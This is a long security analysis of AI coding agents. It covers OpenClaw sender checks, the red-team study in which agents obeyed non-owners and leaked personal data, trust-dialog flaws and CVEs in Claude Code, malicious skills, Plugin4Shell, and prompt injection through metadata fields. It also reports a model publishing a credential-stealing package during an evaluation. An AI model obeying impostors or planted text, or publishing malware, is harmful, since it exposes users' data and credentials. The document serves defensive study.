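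Pairing is secure only if the records it creates are protected. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported in a threat analysis that OpenClaw stores pairing credentials in unencrypted files. Pairing also can't detect that someone has taken over an approved chat account. Some platforms therefore set stricter requirements for channels used for riskier actions. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, lets chat channels relay permission prompts only if they have a trusted way to identify senders, because a reply can authorize an action on the machine.

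### When agents judge identity themselves

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested whether a capable model could work out whom to obey (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, lasting memory, unrestricted shell access and accounts on Discord, a group chat service. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it too. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

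The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher without involving the owner. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, another agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. A fourth agent refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent the number along with bank and medical details.

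The agents also refused many requests. One would not forge an email's sender, despite several attempts to present this as a harmless exercise. Another would not alter stored emails directly. More than 14 variations of fake configuration commands and fake administrator tags failed. In one case, an agent refused to move a file and warned a second agent, which had already complied with the same researcher, that the requests looked like manipulation. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy.

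The agents' refusals depended more on how harmful a request looked than on who made it. This is a serious problem for access control, because a request to list some files looks equally harmless whether it comes from an owner or a stranger, and often only the sender's identity makes it unacceptable.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files and reassigned administrative access. The channel adapters had the same error in their code, but the agent made it only some of the time.

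Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but a rule in the prompt only makes the agent less likely to mistake someone else for the owner. The harness could instead compare the sender's ID with the owner's and block the researcher's account, even in a new conversation.

Even a correct refusal could rest on poor reasoning. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, and both rejected the claim. They then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, but an impostor using the account would also have confirmed this. An owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control by talking to the agents. A platform needs a recovery route outside the chat, such as a command that works only for someone logged in to the gateway's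 machine.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often agents make these mistakes, and newer models may do better. The participants could already reach the agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well OpenClaw's sender checks keep strangers out. It does show that once the harness accepts someone's messages, the model is not a dependable second check on who they are.

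*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a deterministic check that sees only an instruction's text can't reliably tell whether the writer has permission, however good the model is. Suppose two people write exactly the same text, but only one of them has permission for the action it leads to. The check must give the same answer both times, so it will either let the unauthorized person through or refuse the authorized one. Information about who wrote the text therefore has to come from outside the model. The harness could add a reliable label to the text, but the guarantee would then depend on the model always respecting the label, and the paper's proof assumes a model that may do anything.

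### Sharing an agent

Once the gateway knows who each person is, it can give people different permissions. OpenClaw lets operators assign roles that limit which sessions and agents a person can use and whether their new sessions must run in a sandbox. The gateway uses each request's parameters to determine which permission it needs, and denies unclassified types of request. According to OpenClaw, a role can reduce a connection's permissions but never add to them. These limits apply only if the operator configures roles.

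Roles suit a team whose members would trust one another with everything the agent can reach. They stop a colleague from changing the wrong settings or interrupting someone else's work. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes them as guardrails, not as isolation between hostile users. An agent with an unrestricted shell could bypass them.

Users need separate installations when one must be unable to reach another's data even by deliberately trying. Examples include a contractor who should see one repository but not the developer's cloud keys, and two customers of a hosting company. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool that gives each customer, or tenant, a complete gateway in its own container, with separate files, credentials and chat accounts. The documentation recommends stronger isolation, such as small virtual machines, for riskier work, and separate machines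 for openly hostile tenants. All tenants on a machine must still trust its administrator, who can read their data.

Separation is awkward when people need to share an agent because they work on the same material. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a stricter rule for shared agents, under which the system allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission for that action. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report that Ben wrote. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben have permission to change the record.

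The rule could work well in a company that already records who wrote each document and what each employee may do. It requires a complete record of every influence on the model, and it can block legitimate work. So far the evidence for it is proofs, checks on simplified models of the system, and benchmark runs in which the agent only read data. It would work poorly in the example of the failing tests. Strangers wrote most of the repository and have no permission to change the developer's copy, so the agent would lose permission to edit the code soon after it started reading.

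## Deciding when project configuration may take effect

Sender checks keep strangers in the chat from giving the agent orders, but strangers may also be able to influence it through files in the repository. Claude Code, Codex and several similar agents read settings files from the folder they start in. Anyone whose changes enter the repository with the failing tests can therefore affect how the agent behaves before the developer types anything.

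Teams have good reasons to want project configuration to take effect. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, a committed settings file gives everyone who clones the repository the same permissions, plugins and hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as the start of a session). In Claude Code, the project's file also overrides the developer's personal settings, and a file in a stranger's repository has the same power as one in a colleague's.

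Settings of this kind can amount to code in several ways:

- They can name programs to start. Hooks do this, and so do definitions of local MCP servers, which the harness launches as ordinary processes on the developer's machine.
- They can set environment variables, named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Some of these determine where the system looks for a program or what a language runtime loads first.
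- They can grant permissions, by listing tool calls that need no approval.
- They can redirect network traffic, for example by changing the address to which the harness sends its requests and the user's API key.

A platform can't make project configuration files safe by filtering out dangerous entries. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that any program can let an environment variable determine what code it runs, so a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete.

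Attackers already use project settings. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. The editor VS Code then ran a task defined in the project. In another case, three malicious packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

### A safe order for loading

Workspace trust is a user's decision to let a project folder influence what a development tool runs. VS Code has a feature of that name, and Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises users to leave a folder in Restricted Mode when in doubt. The decision protects only against what happens after it, so the harness has to start up in the right order:

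1. Load settings from the user and the administrator, and from nowhere else.
2. Read the project's settings as data, without acting on them, and show the user what they ask for.
3. Obtain a decision.
4. Apply the project's settings if the user agreed, or continue in a restricted mode.

Google's *Trusted Folders* describes this order in Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. Before asking whether to trust the folder, the program scans it and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also flags dangerous requests, such as turning off the sandbox, and shows any scan errors. If the user declines, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment files, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool call, even calls the user normally approves automatically. The developer can still work on the tests, but with more interruptions.

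According to the same documentation, the feature is off by default, so many users may never see the dialog. Gemini CLI also shows the dialog only once per folder. It lets users trust a parent folder and everything inside it, which is convenient for a directory of their own projects but risky if they later clone a stranger's repository there.

Claude Code treats settings that restrict the agent differently from settings that give it more freedom. According to Anthropic, rules in a committed file that forbid an action or require a prompt apply immediately. Rules that allow an action, extra directories, plugin sources and most environment variables take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Some settings never take effect from a repository file. This division is sensible because a stranger who adds a restriction can be a nuisance but gains no access.

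### Settings that took effect too early

Several flaws in Claude Code came from getting this order wrong. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the public record for CVE-2025-59536, describes how the program could run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, says the flaw involved project MCP servers, which could start before the user had answered the dialog until a fix made them wait.

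According to *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, a repository could change the address Claude Code used for Anthropic's API. Claude Code then sent requests to that address before showing the trust prompt, which could leak the user's API key. A reviewer who looked only for programs starting before the prompt would have missed this, because no program from the project was involved.

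In CVE-2026-33068, Claude Code determined its permission mode from all the settings files, including the repository's, before deciding whether to show the workspace trust dialog. *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how a repository could select the mode that bypasses permission prompts and so suppress the trust dialog too. *CVE-2026-33068*, the entry from the Dutch cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), classifies the weakness as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision".

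Utevsky says version 2.1.53 fixed that flaw by blocking the setting from project files. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the bypass mode could still take effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257. The earlier release fixed the missing dialog, and the later one stopped repositories from choosing the mode.

Writing for the software company Sonar, Nizry reported in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that two more settings ran commands too early. One names a script that supplies an API key, and the other defines hooks.

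Utevsky criticizes Anthropic for fixing individual settings without reviewing the practice of accepting them from projects. A more durable fix would be a loader that returns no project settings until it has a trust decision. Any setting a developer added later would then wait for that decision automatically.

### Programs that run in the background

A harness can load its own settings correctly and still run project code by starting another program that reads the project's configuration. For example, Claude Code runs git to learn about the repository. Git reads its own settings from the project folder, and some of them name programs for git to run.

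Nizry found that Claude Code ran a git status check before the trust dialog. Version 2.0.34 stopped doing so, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands at that stage, and one of them could also start a program of the attacker's choice. The first fix had removed one command, but the problem was running any git command in an untrusted folder. Anthropic's later patches delayed the risky operations until after the dialog.

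Nizry notes that the same status check had let attackers bypass the trust dialogs in VS Code and in JetBrains' development tools several years earlier. Package managers can create the same problem. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes project plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, that could run before Claude Code's trust dialog.

| Flaw | Product | What happened before the user agreed | Date | Fixed in |
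|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-43891 | VS Code | Git ran a program named by the project | 2021 | 1.63.1 |
| CVE-2022-24346 | JetBrains development tools | Git ran a program named by the project | 2022 | 2021.3.1 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | Project code ran | October 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2025-65099 | Claude Code | Yarn plugins ran | November 2025 | 1.0.39 |
| Nizry's findings | Claude Code | Git, a key script or hooks ran project commands | December 2025 | 2.0.71 |
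| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | API requests went to an address set by the project | January 2026 | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Claude Code | A project setting suppressed the dialog | March 2026 | 2.1.53 |

In late 2026, Anthropic was still correcting when trust checks happen. Its changelog records that since 30 October, the code-review command /ultrareview has checked workspace trust before running git. Since 6 November, a folder that the user adds to a session has needed its own trust decision before it can register plugin sources.

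Background programs remain a risk after the user trusts a project. Datadog Security Labs showed that a trusted project could use environment settings to make Claude Code run the project's own program instead of git. A change on 9 November made Claude Code on Windows skip relative and network locations when it looks for programs it starts itself. The changelog entry covers only Windows.

### When nobody is there to answer

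Many teams also run agents on build servers, which test each proposed change automatically. These runs have no terminal where a person could answer a trust dialog.

According to Anthropic's MCP documentation, Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without asking in unattended runs, sessions started through its developer kit, and most cloud sessions. Utevsky adds that Anthropic's official action for GitHub's build service enables these servers automatically. If a team runs the action on proposals from outside contributors, a stranger can start a program on the build machine with access to any credentials available to the job. To confirm this, Adversa ran the action on its own test repository, and a planted secret reached an outside address within seconds.

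Here the platform treats the absence of a dialog as consent. When Gemini CLI's trust feature is on, it instead stops with an error in an untrusted folder, and the operator has to pass an option to continue. This fails closed and leaves the decision to the person who wrote the build job, who should know whether it handles strangers' changes. The protection is lost if that person adds the option everywhere just to avoid the error.

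Claude Code users can get a similar result by excluding project settings from unattended runs or by loading only the servers they name at startup. Utevsky advises against running the agent on unreviewed proposals and recommends keeping deployment keys off any machine that does. Anthropic goes further in one kind of cloud session, the threads within a project, by not applying a repository's permission rules, hooks or environment settings.

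### The TrustFall dispute

*TrustFall* concerns what happens after the user agrees. Utevsky tested four command-line agents and found that all of them could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the folder. The servers run outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges, and they start before the model has done anything. The four dialogs differed in how much they disclosed:

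| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for all project configuration, so a user who accepts it consents to everything that configuration does. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user answered the dialog, but running code after the user accepts is intended behavior.

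This position has merit. A single boundary is easy to state and test, and the dialog does warn that Claude Code will be able to execute files. A developer fixing failing tests will run the project's code within minutes anyway, so letting them refuse MCP servers separately would protect very little. Listing the servers could also create false confidence, because a project has many other ways to start a program. Datadog Security Labs makes the related point that a reviewer has to find every hiding place, because an attacker needs only one.

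Utevsky accepts Anthropic's choice of boundary but argues that users don't get enough information to consent. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and users could trust the folder while keeping its MCP servers disabled. The newer dialog contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and refers to executing files "here", although an MCP server can read the developer's cloud keys and other projects.

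He also objects that the warnings are inconsistent. When a project tried to turn off permission prompts, the version he tested showed a separate red warning with refusal preselected. Approving the project's own MCP servers brought no such warning, even though a server starts without the model having to choose any action. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that having the extra warning on one as defense in depth does not mean the other is missing a boundary.

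The argument that the developer would run the code anyway is convincing for someone about to run the tests, but much weaker for someone who opens an unfamiliar repository to ask the agent what the code does and may reasonably expect another question before anything runs. That person's agreement to a general question is informed consent only if the dialog makes clear that the project can start programs immediately, with access to everything the user can reach. The wording Utevsky examined does not make this clear.

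A list of servers would help a careful reader notice something odd, but it can't show that a server is harmless, and attackers can choose ordinary names. Utevsky compared dialogs and observed what started, but he did not test how developers understood the dialogs. So it is unclear how many people would decide differently with better wording, especially if they see such dialogs every day and approve them out of habit.

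He proposes that approvals for a project's servers should count only when they come from outside the project, and that each new server should need its own approval and be refused by default. Claude Code now does part of this. Anthropic's security documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for project servers in interactive sessions. Claude Code also ignores approvals contained in the repository until the user trusts the folder. Once the user trusts it, those approvals apparently count, so a repository could still approve its own servers before the user is asked about them.

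Organizations can close this gap with managed settings, which an administrator sets centrally and a project can't override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's technology chief, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company has rarely seen customers configure them securely. Individual developers can also put a managed settings file on their own machines, but they have to know that it exists.

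### What a hash of a hook verifies

OpenAI added a second decision for hooks in Codex. Since version 0.122.0, Codex has not loaded hooks from untrusted projects. Since 0.129.0, it has also computed a hash, or fingerprint, of each command hook's exact definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews that definition. Hooks that an administrator manages are exempt from this review. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

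Codex requires the developer to review each hook because a single decision to trust the repository would let hooks added or changed later run unreviewed. If a contributor adds a hook or changes the command in an existing one, the folder is still trusted, but the new or changed hook has no reviewed hash, so Codex will not run it until the developer has looked at it.

Datadog Security Labs found that the hash covers only the hook's definition. Suppose a developer approves a hook that runs a formatting script from the repository. A contributor can then rewrite the script without changing the hook, so the hash will still match and Codex will run the new code. The check shows only that Codex will issue the command the developer reviewed, not that the code it runs is unchanged.

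Including the script in the hash would catch that change, but the script may load other files or call programs elsewhere on the machine. A complete hash would have to cover everything the hook could run. Most teams would find it more practical to keep approved hook scripts in a folder that the project can't write to, and allow hooks to run only from there. Even then, a script's behavior could change if it reads instructions from the repository.

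The review also applied only to hooks. Datadog Security Labs found that a malicious repository could get the same result without declaring a hook. Codex started MCP servers from the project's configuration as soon as the user trusted the folder, before the first prompt and without a second review. A platform that reviews hooks should therefore apply the same check to every program the project can start. This is easier if the harness starts all such programs through one function, because a new feature then could not bypass the review by accident.

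### Settings that the agent can change

Untrusted settings can come from the agent itself as well as from project files. Some agents can edit their own configuration, so an operator can change the model or a prompt by asking in chat. A manipulated agent could use the same ability to remove its own restrictions.

OpenClaw tried to prevent this with a list of settings that the agent could not change. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the maintainers kept the list by hand, and it fell behind as OpenClaw gained new settings. Planted text could then lead the model to change settings for command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies. Because the gateway saved these changes, they could outlast a restart.

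Only the owner's sessions could use the tool for changing settings, but OpenClaw still rated the flaw high severity because it does not trust the model even in those sessions.

Release 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden edits with a list of permitted ones. The agent can now change only a narrow set of prompt and model settings and the rules for when a mention in a group chat wakes it. The gateway tool rejects every other edit, so operators have to make those changes themselves. If a developer adds a setting but forgets to update the list, the agent can't change the new setting, which is much safer than the old default of allowing the change.

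The new list controls only one tool, so an agent with an unrestricted shell might still edit the settings file directly. The file also needs protection from the agent's commands. Claude Code has a similar gap. Its file tools prompt the user before editing settings files and, since 30 October 2026, before editing the local copy of an organization's managed settings. But according to Anthropic's security documentation, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

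The risk is greater because Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most changes to the running session, including changes to permissions and hooks. If the agent edits the project's settings while fixing the tests, the edit can take effect before the developer has reviewed any of the agent's work.

The same question arises for extensions that the agent writes for itself, such as the mods Claude can write during a session. Anthropic has loosened a check on these. Since 9 November, mods turn on without asking in auto mode, the usual starting mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A mod's tool calls raise no permission prompt, though the user's deny rules and the organization's policy still apply to them. Anyone who relies on prompts to control Claude Code should replace the most important ones with deny rules.

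### A reviewer's checklist

- **Inventory:** List every setting a repository can supply. For each one, decide whether it applies immediately, waits for trust or never applies from a repository. New settings should never apply until someone has classified them.
- **Startup:** Record every process and network request between launch and the user's answer. None should depend on the project's files, including through git or a package manager.
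- **The decision itself:** Check that the stored trust decision, and every setting that determines whether the dialog appears, comes from outside the project folder.
- **Refusal:** Decline trust and confirm that the agent still works, with the project's hooks, MCP servers, environment settings and permission grants all off.
- **Wording:** Ask someone who has never used the product what the dialog allows. They should understand that programs may start immediately with access to their whole account.
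- **Later changes:** In a trusted folder, change a hook, then a script that the hook calls, then an MCP server definition. Note which changes prompt a new review, and document the ones that don't.
- **Unattended runs:** Start the agent on a build server in an untrusted folder. It should stop, or run without the project's settings.
- **Self-editing:** Have the agent try to change its own settings with every tool it has, including the shell. Only edits on the permitted list should succeed.
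- **Unfamiliar projects:** Give developers a disposable environment without credentials for opening repositories they can't vouch for.

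## Checking skills, plugins and tool servers before they load

Project settings arrive with a repository, but users usually choose to install an extension. Installing one can give its publisher as much power over the agent as the operator has. For example, the developer with the failing tests might install a skill for the project's test framework. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* describes a skill as a folder with a required file of instructions and optional scripts, reference documents and templates.

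The instructions go into the model's context. OpenClaw loads them at the start of a session, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that it trusts them as much as the operator's own. Codex can also choose a skill itself based on the request, so the developer may not notice which one is in use. The scripts run with the same access to files and accounts as the agent's other commands.

A local MCP server starts with the user's full privileges, as the project servers in *TrustFall* did. A remote server can't open the user's files directly, but its owner receives whatever the agent sends and can change the tools at any time.

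A plugin can bundle skills, hooks and MCP server settings, according to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a Claude Code plugin inherits all the user's permissions and that none runs in a sandbox.

A platform therefore needs answers to four questions before it loads an extension:

- Who published it?
- Is this the version that somebody reviewed?
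- What does it do?
- What may it reach?

Software can answer the first two questions by comparing the extension with a stored key or hash, and it can enforce an answer to the fourth. The third is harder because it requires judging code and prose, and most of the malicious skills found in 2026 exploited that difficulty.

### Counting the malicious skills

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills. The security company Koi Security published the best-known count in early February 2026, reporting 341 malicious skills among 2,857. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of OpenClaw skills, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites two broader studies, *ToxicSkills* by the security company Snyk and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills.

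| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Snyk's *ToxicSkills* | Skills from community registries | Skills with at least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Later analysis cited by Trent | Nearly 100,000 | Confirmed malicious skills | 157 (about 0.16%) |

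Snyk's percentage is the highest partly because its definition is the broadest. Its critical issues include exposed secrets, so a skill would count if an honest developer had left a password in it. The later analysis included only skills confirmed as malicious. More than half of those came from a single attacker, so one campaign can change such a count considerably.

The first two studies are harder to reconcile because they examined similar numbers of OpenClaw skills at around the same time. *ClawdPwned* gives no collection date in its abstract, but it reports just over 141,000 GitHub stars for OpenClaw, which the project reached within weeks of its relaunch in late January. Its sample is 301 skills smaller than Koi's. If the samples otherwise matched and ClawHub had already removed 301 of the skills Koi reported, 40 would have remained, close to *ClawdPwned*'s 49. That would explain most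 of the gap, but different standards for calling a skill malicious could also explain it.

Those standards matter in individual cases. One of the 49 skills collects full credit card details and makes purchases without asking. This is dangerous, but a careless author could have written it without meaning to steal anything. Another extracts the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets through a password-protected program, which is much harder to attribute to carelessness. *ClawdPwned* also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must describe some other group.

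These figures count every skill equally, whether or not anyone uses it, so they don't measure the chance that a particular installation will do harm. In *Plugin4Shell*, the security company AIR reports that it gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a malicious skill it built as an experiment. A registry could remove hundreds of obscure skills and still leave most of its users at risk from one popular skill.

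### When the user carries out the attack

The ClawHavoc campaign used skills with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The harness could have stopped this, because the agent needed a tool call to run the program.

A fake finance skill avoided even that obstacle. Suwansathit and colleagues describe it as a two-stage dropper, malware whose first stage fetches and installs a second, and say it ran entirely within the model's context. The agent relayed the skill's installation instructions to the user, who carried them out.

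OpenClaw's command filter had nothing to inspect, because the agent only wrote a message. A sandbox around the agent's tools would not have helped, because the user ran the program outside it. The request would have looked normal to the user, since many tools need other software installed first and the advice came from an agent the user had chosen to rely on.

Attackers have also exploited this trust without a malicious skill. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by the security company Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant. The assistant then recommended a poisoned package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code, and the attacker then spread a worm through about 100 of the victim's internal repositories.

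Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) covers research that traced installations of unverified code to coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said the agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the docs either.

The best opportunity to stop the finance skill was before it loaded, when a reviewer could have asked why it needed the user to install a program by hand. A platform could require every skill to list the software it needs in a fixed format, and the harness would install that software from approved sources. A skill that asked the user to install something manually would then look suspicious. Extensions don't always list their requirements today. An audit on OpenClaw's registry describes a security plugin that depends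 on a separately installed program it never formally declares. The audit advises users to make sure they trust that program, since the plugin will run it.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

A plugin marketplace is a catalog that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often a git repository that the plugin's author controls. The author can change the repository after a review, so the catalog can pin the plugin to a commit, a snapshot of the repository identified by a 40-character hash. GitHub's plugin reference recommends pins for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which an author might use to substitute different code.

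Pins are optional, though. Red Hat points out that a user who reinstalls without one gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at the time.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that pins had not provided this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit from git but did not check that they had received it. Git can interpret a name in more than one way, and the owner of a plugin's repository could use this to supply other code. The agent would then report that it had installed the reviewed version. The flaw in Gemini CLI was slightly different. It fetched the right commit, but a later step could still install something else.

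An attacker first had to control the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get control: the author turns dishonest, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the attacker could then replace a harmless plugin already on the machine without the victim doing anything. AIR therefore calls the flaw "zero-click", although the user must have installed the plugin at some point.

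AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat sound large. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but OpenClaw already had 28 advisories about plugins and skills by April. The flaw itself is not in doubt, because OpenAI's changelog lists a matching fix.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix. After git has placed the files on disk, the agent checks which commit they belong to and stops if that is not the pinned commit.

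| Agent | Fixed version | Public record as of late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR in June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about checking the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it has deprecated the product and won't patch it |

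Digital Matters found no vendor advisory and no CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Keeping quiet in June made sense while other agents were still vulnerable. But even after the disclosure, a company that relies on release notes or CVE records to decide when to update would have had no official warning about its old copies of Claude Code.

A marketplace can't repair this flaw for its users, because the agent uses the pin to fetch the files. The marketplace can refuse repositories on hosts that allow the ambiguous names, but according to AIR, this would not protect Gemini CLI. A company that has to use an unfixed agent would do better to copy each reviewed plugin into a repository that only its own staff can change and point its catalog there. An attacker who takes over the original repository then can't affect the company's copy.

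Even a working pin covers only the plugin's repository. According to GitHub, a catalog entry can supply MCP servers for a plugin that has no server configuration of its own, so reviewers have to read the catalog as well. Copilot's command-line agent also silently ignores a plugin's skill if the project contains a skill of the same name. A developer could install a reviewed testing skill and end up using a stranger's version from the project's repository. A platform should warn about such conflicts and show where each loaded skill came from.

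### What the remedies prove

The finance skill was malicious from the start, whereas Plugin4Shell let an attacker replace a plugin that had passed review, so the two are useful test cases for different points of failure.

| Remedy | What it establishes | Against the fake finance skill | Against a plugin swapped after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved these files | No help if the attacker signs the skill | Works if the attacker lacks the key |
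| Content hash, checked after download | The files match a chosen version | No help, because the chosen version is malicious | Works |
| Registry scan | The scanner found no warning signs in the files it read | Might flag the instructions | Works only if it scans the replacement |
| Human review | A person judged one version acceptable | Likely to work if the person reads the instructions | Needs a hash check as well |
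| Declared permissions | What the author says the extension needs | No help once the user runs the program | Limits the damage if the harness enforces them |
| Isolation | The extension's programs can reach only certain resources | No help once the user runs the program | Limits the damage |

To sign an extension, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from its files. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files haven't changed since. This check doesn't examine what the code does, so a signed password stealer can pass it. Publisher badges have the same limit. When JetBrains, which makes development tools, remotely disabled 15 compromised plugins in 2026, it reminded customers in its notice that a Verified Vendor badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. A signature or badge does make it easier to trace a harmful plugin to its publisher and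 to block everything else that publisher has released.

A stolen key or a change of owner can also make a signature unreliable. A content hash doesn't depend on the publisher staying honest, but the platform has to compute it from the files it received, and somebody has to approve a new hash for every update. That work is a good reason for registries to keep updates small and show reviewers exactly what changed.

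**Scanning** is the only one of these remedies that registries can apply to thousands of extensions a day, but it checks files only as they are at the time of the scan. If a skill has the agent download a script, the script's owner can change it afterward. The scanner can flag the download instruction, but many legitimate skills also download files. One plugin on OpenClaw's registry has 163 findings, including a warning that its code installs further packages without visible confirmation from the user.

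That plugin also shows how false alarms can make scanning less useful. According to comments in its source code, the author wrote some file access indirectly to avoid false positives from OpenClaw's scanner. The scanner then flagged the indirect code because it hid what the plugin was doing. The author may have been honest, but an attacker could write the same code and comments.

Scanners that use language models make other kinds of mistakes. In February 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) rated a plugin-installing skill high risk, partly because it told the agent to download and run code from unknown repositories. That warning was fair, but the report also called the skill suspicious for mentioning "non-existent models", including GPT 5.2. OpenAI had announced a coding version of that model two months earlier.

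A clean result can also mean that the scanner didn't read everything. For the security plugin with the undeclared requirement, OpenClaw's registry reported medium confidence because it had received only part of the main code file. The registry disclosed this in its audit, and an installer should show the same information next to any "passed" label.

Some scanners run a package to see what it does, which puts the scanner itself at risk. Trent describes an incident, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI during a security evaluation with faulty isolation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the package stole its credentials. Scanners that run packages therefore need to be on machines that hold no useful secrets.

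**Human review** is slower, but a person can judge whether an instruction makes sense for the skill's stated purpose. This matters most for the prose in a skill, because registries scan it for malicious text but their scanners can't reliably tell a harmful instruction from an unusual one. Red Hat slightly overstates the problem when it describes malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill as the one part of a plugin with no automated defense. A company could reasonably save human review for extensions that many employees use or that can reach important data, and refuse everything else by default.

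**Declared permissions** would give reviewers something specific to check. The developer might accept a testing skill that requests access to read the project folder, but should question a request for cloud keys. *ClawdPwned* proposes that skills list their permissions and receive only the secrets they need. The Agent Plugins 1.0 format, as GitHub documents it, has fields for a plugin's name, version, author and license, but no standard field for permissions. A developer of one agent could add a permission list in the field reserved for product-specific data, but other agents would ignore it. Unless the harness enforces the list, users have to trust the plugin's author to keep to it.

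Isolation can enforce those limits, and it suits MCP servers particularly well because a local server is already a separate process. The harness can start it in a container that holds one folder and no credentials, so the server can't read the developer's cloud keys even if the reviewers missed something.

A skill's instructions can't be isolated in this way, because a model that follows them acts through the agent's own tools. So for the testing skill, the developer depends much more on someone having read the text and on the harness checking that it hasn't changed since.

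## Handling untrusted text that the agent reads while working

A reviewer can read a skill before the agent loads it, but nobody reviews an error message before the agent reads it. While fixing failing tests, the agent reads source files, comments and test output in the same stream of text as the developer's request. The harness can mark where the outside text starts and ends, but the marks only influence the model's next prediction, as does the text between them.

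### Fields that looked harmless

Suwansathit and colleagues describe four OpenClaw advisories in which text from outside reached the model through fields that the developers had treated as plain information:

- details of a Slack channel, which OpenClaw put at the start of the system prompt
- headers from Sentry logs, which it copied into the context word for word
- the names of resource links, which it displayed as the agent's memory
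- parts of file paths, which it included in the context about the workspace

The developers' assumption would have been sound in ordinary software, where a channel description or folder name can't do anything by itself. In an agent, anyone who can edit such a field can write text that the model will read. In the Slack case, the model received that text alongside the operator's rules.

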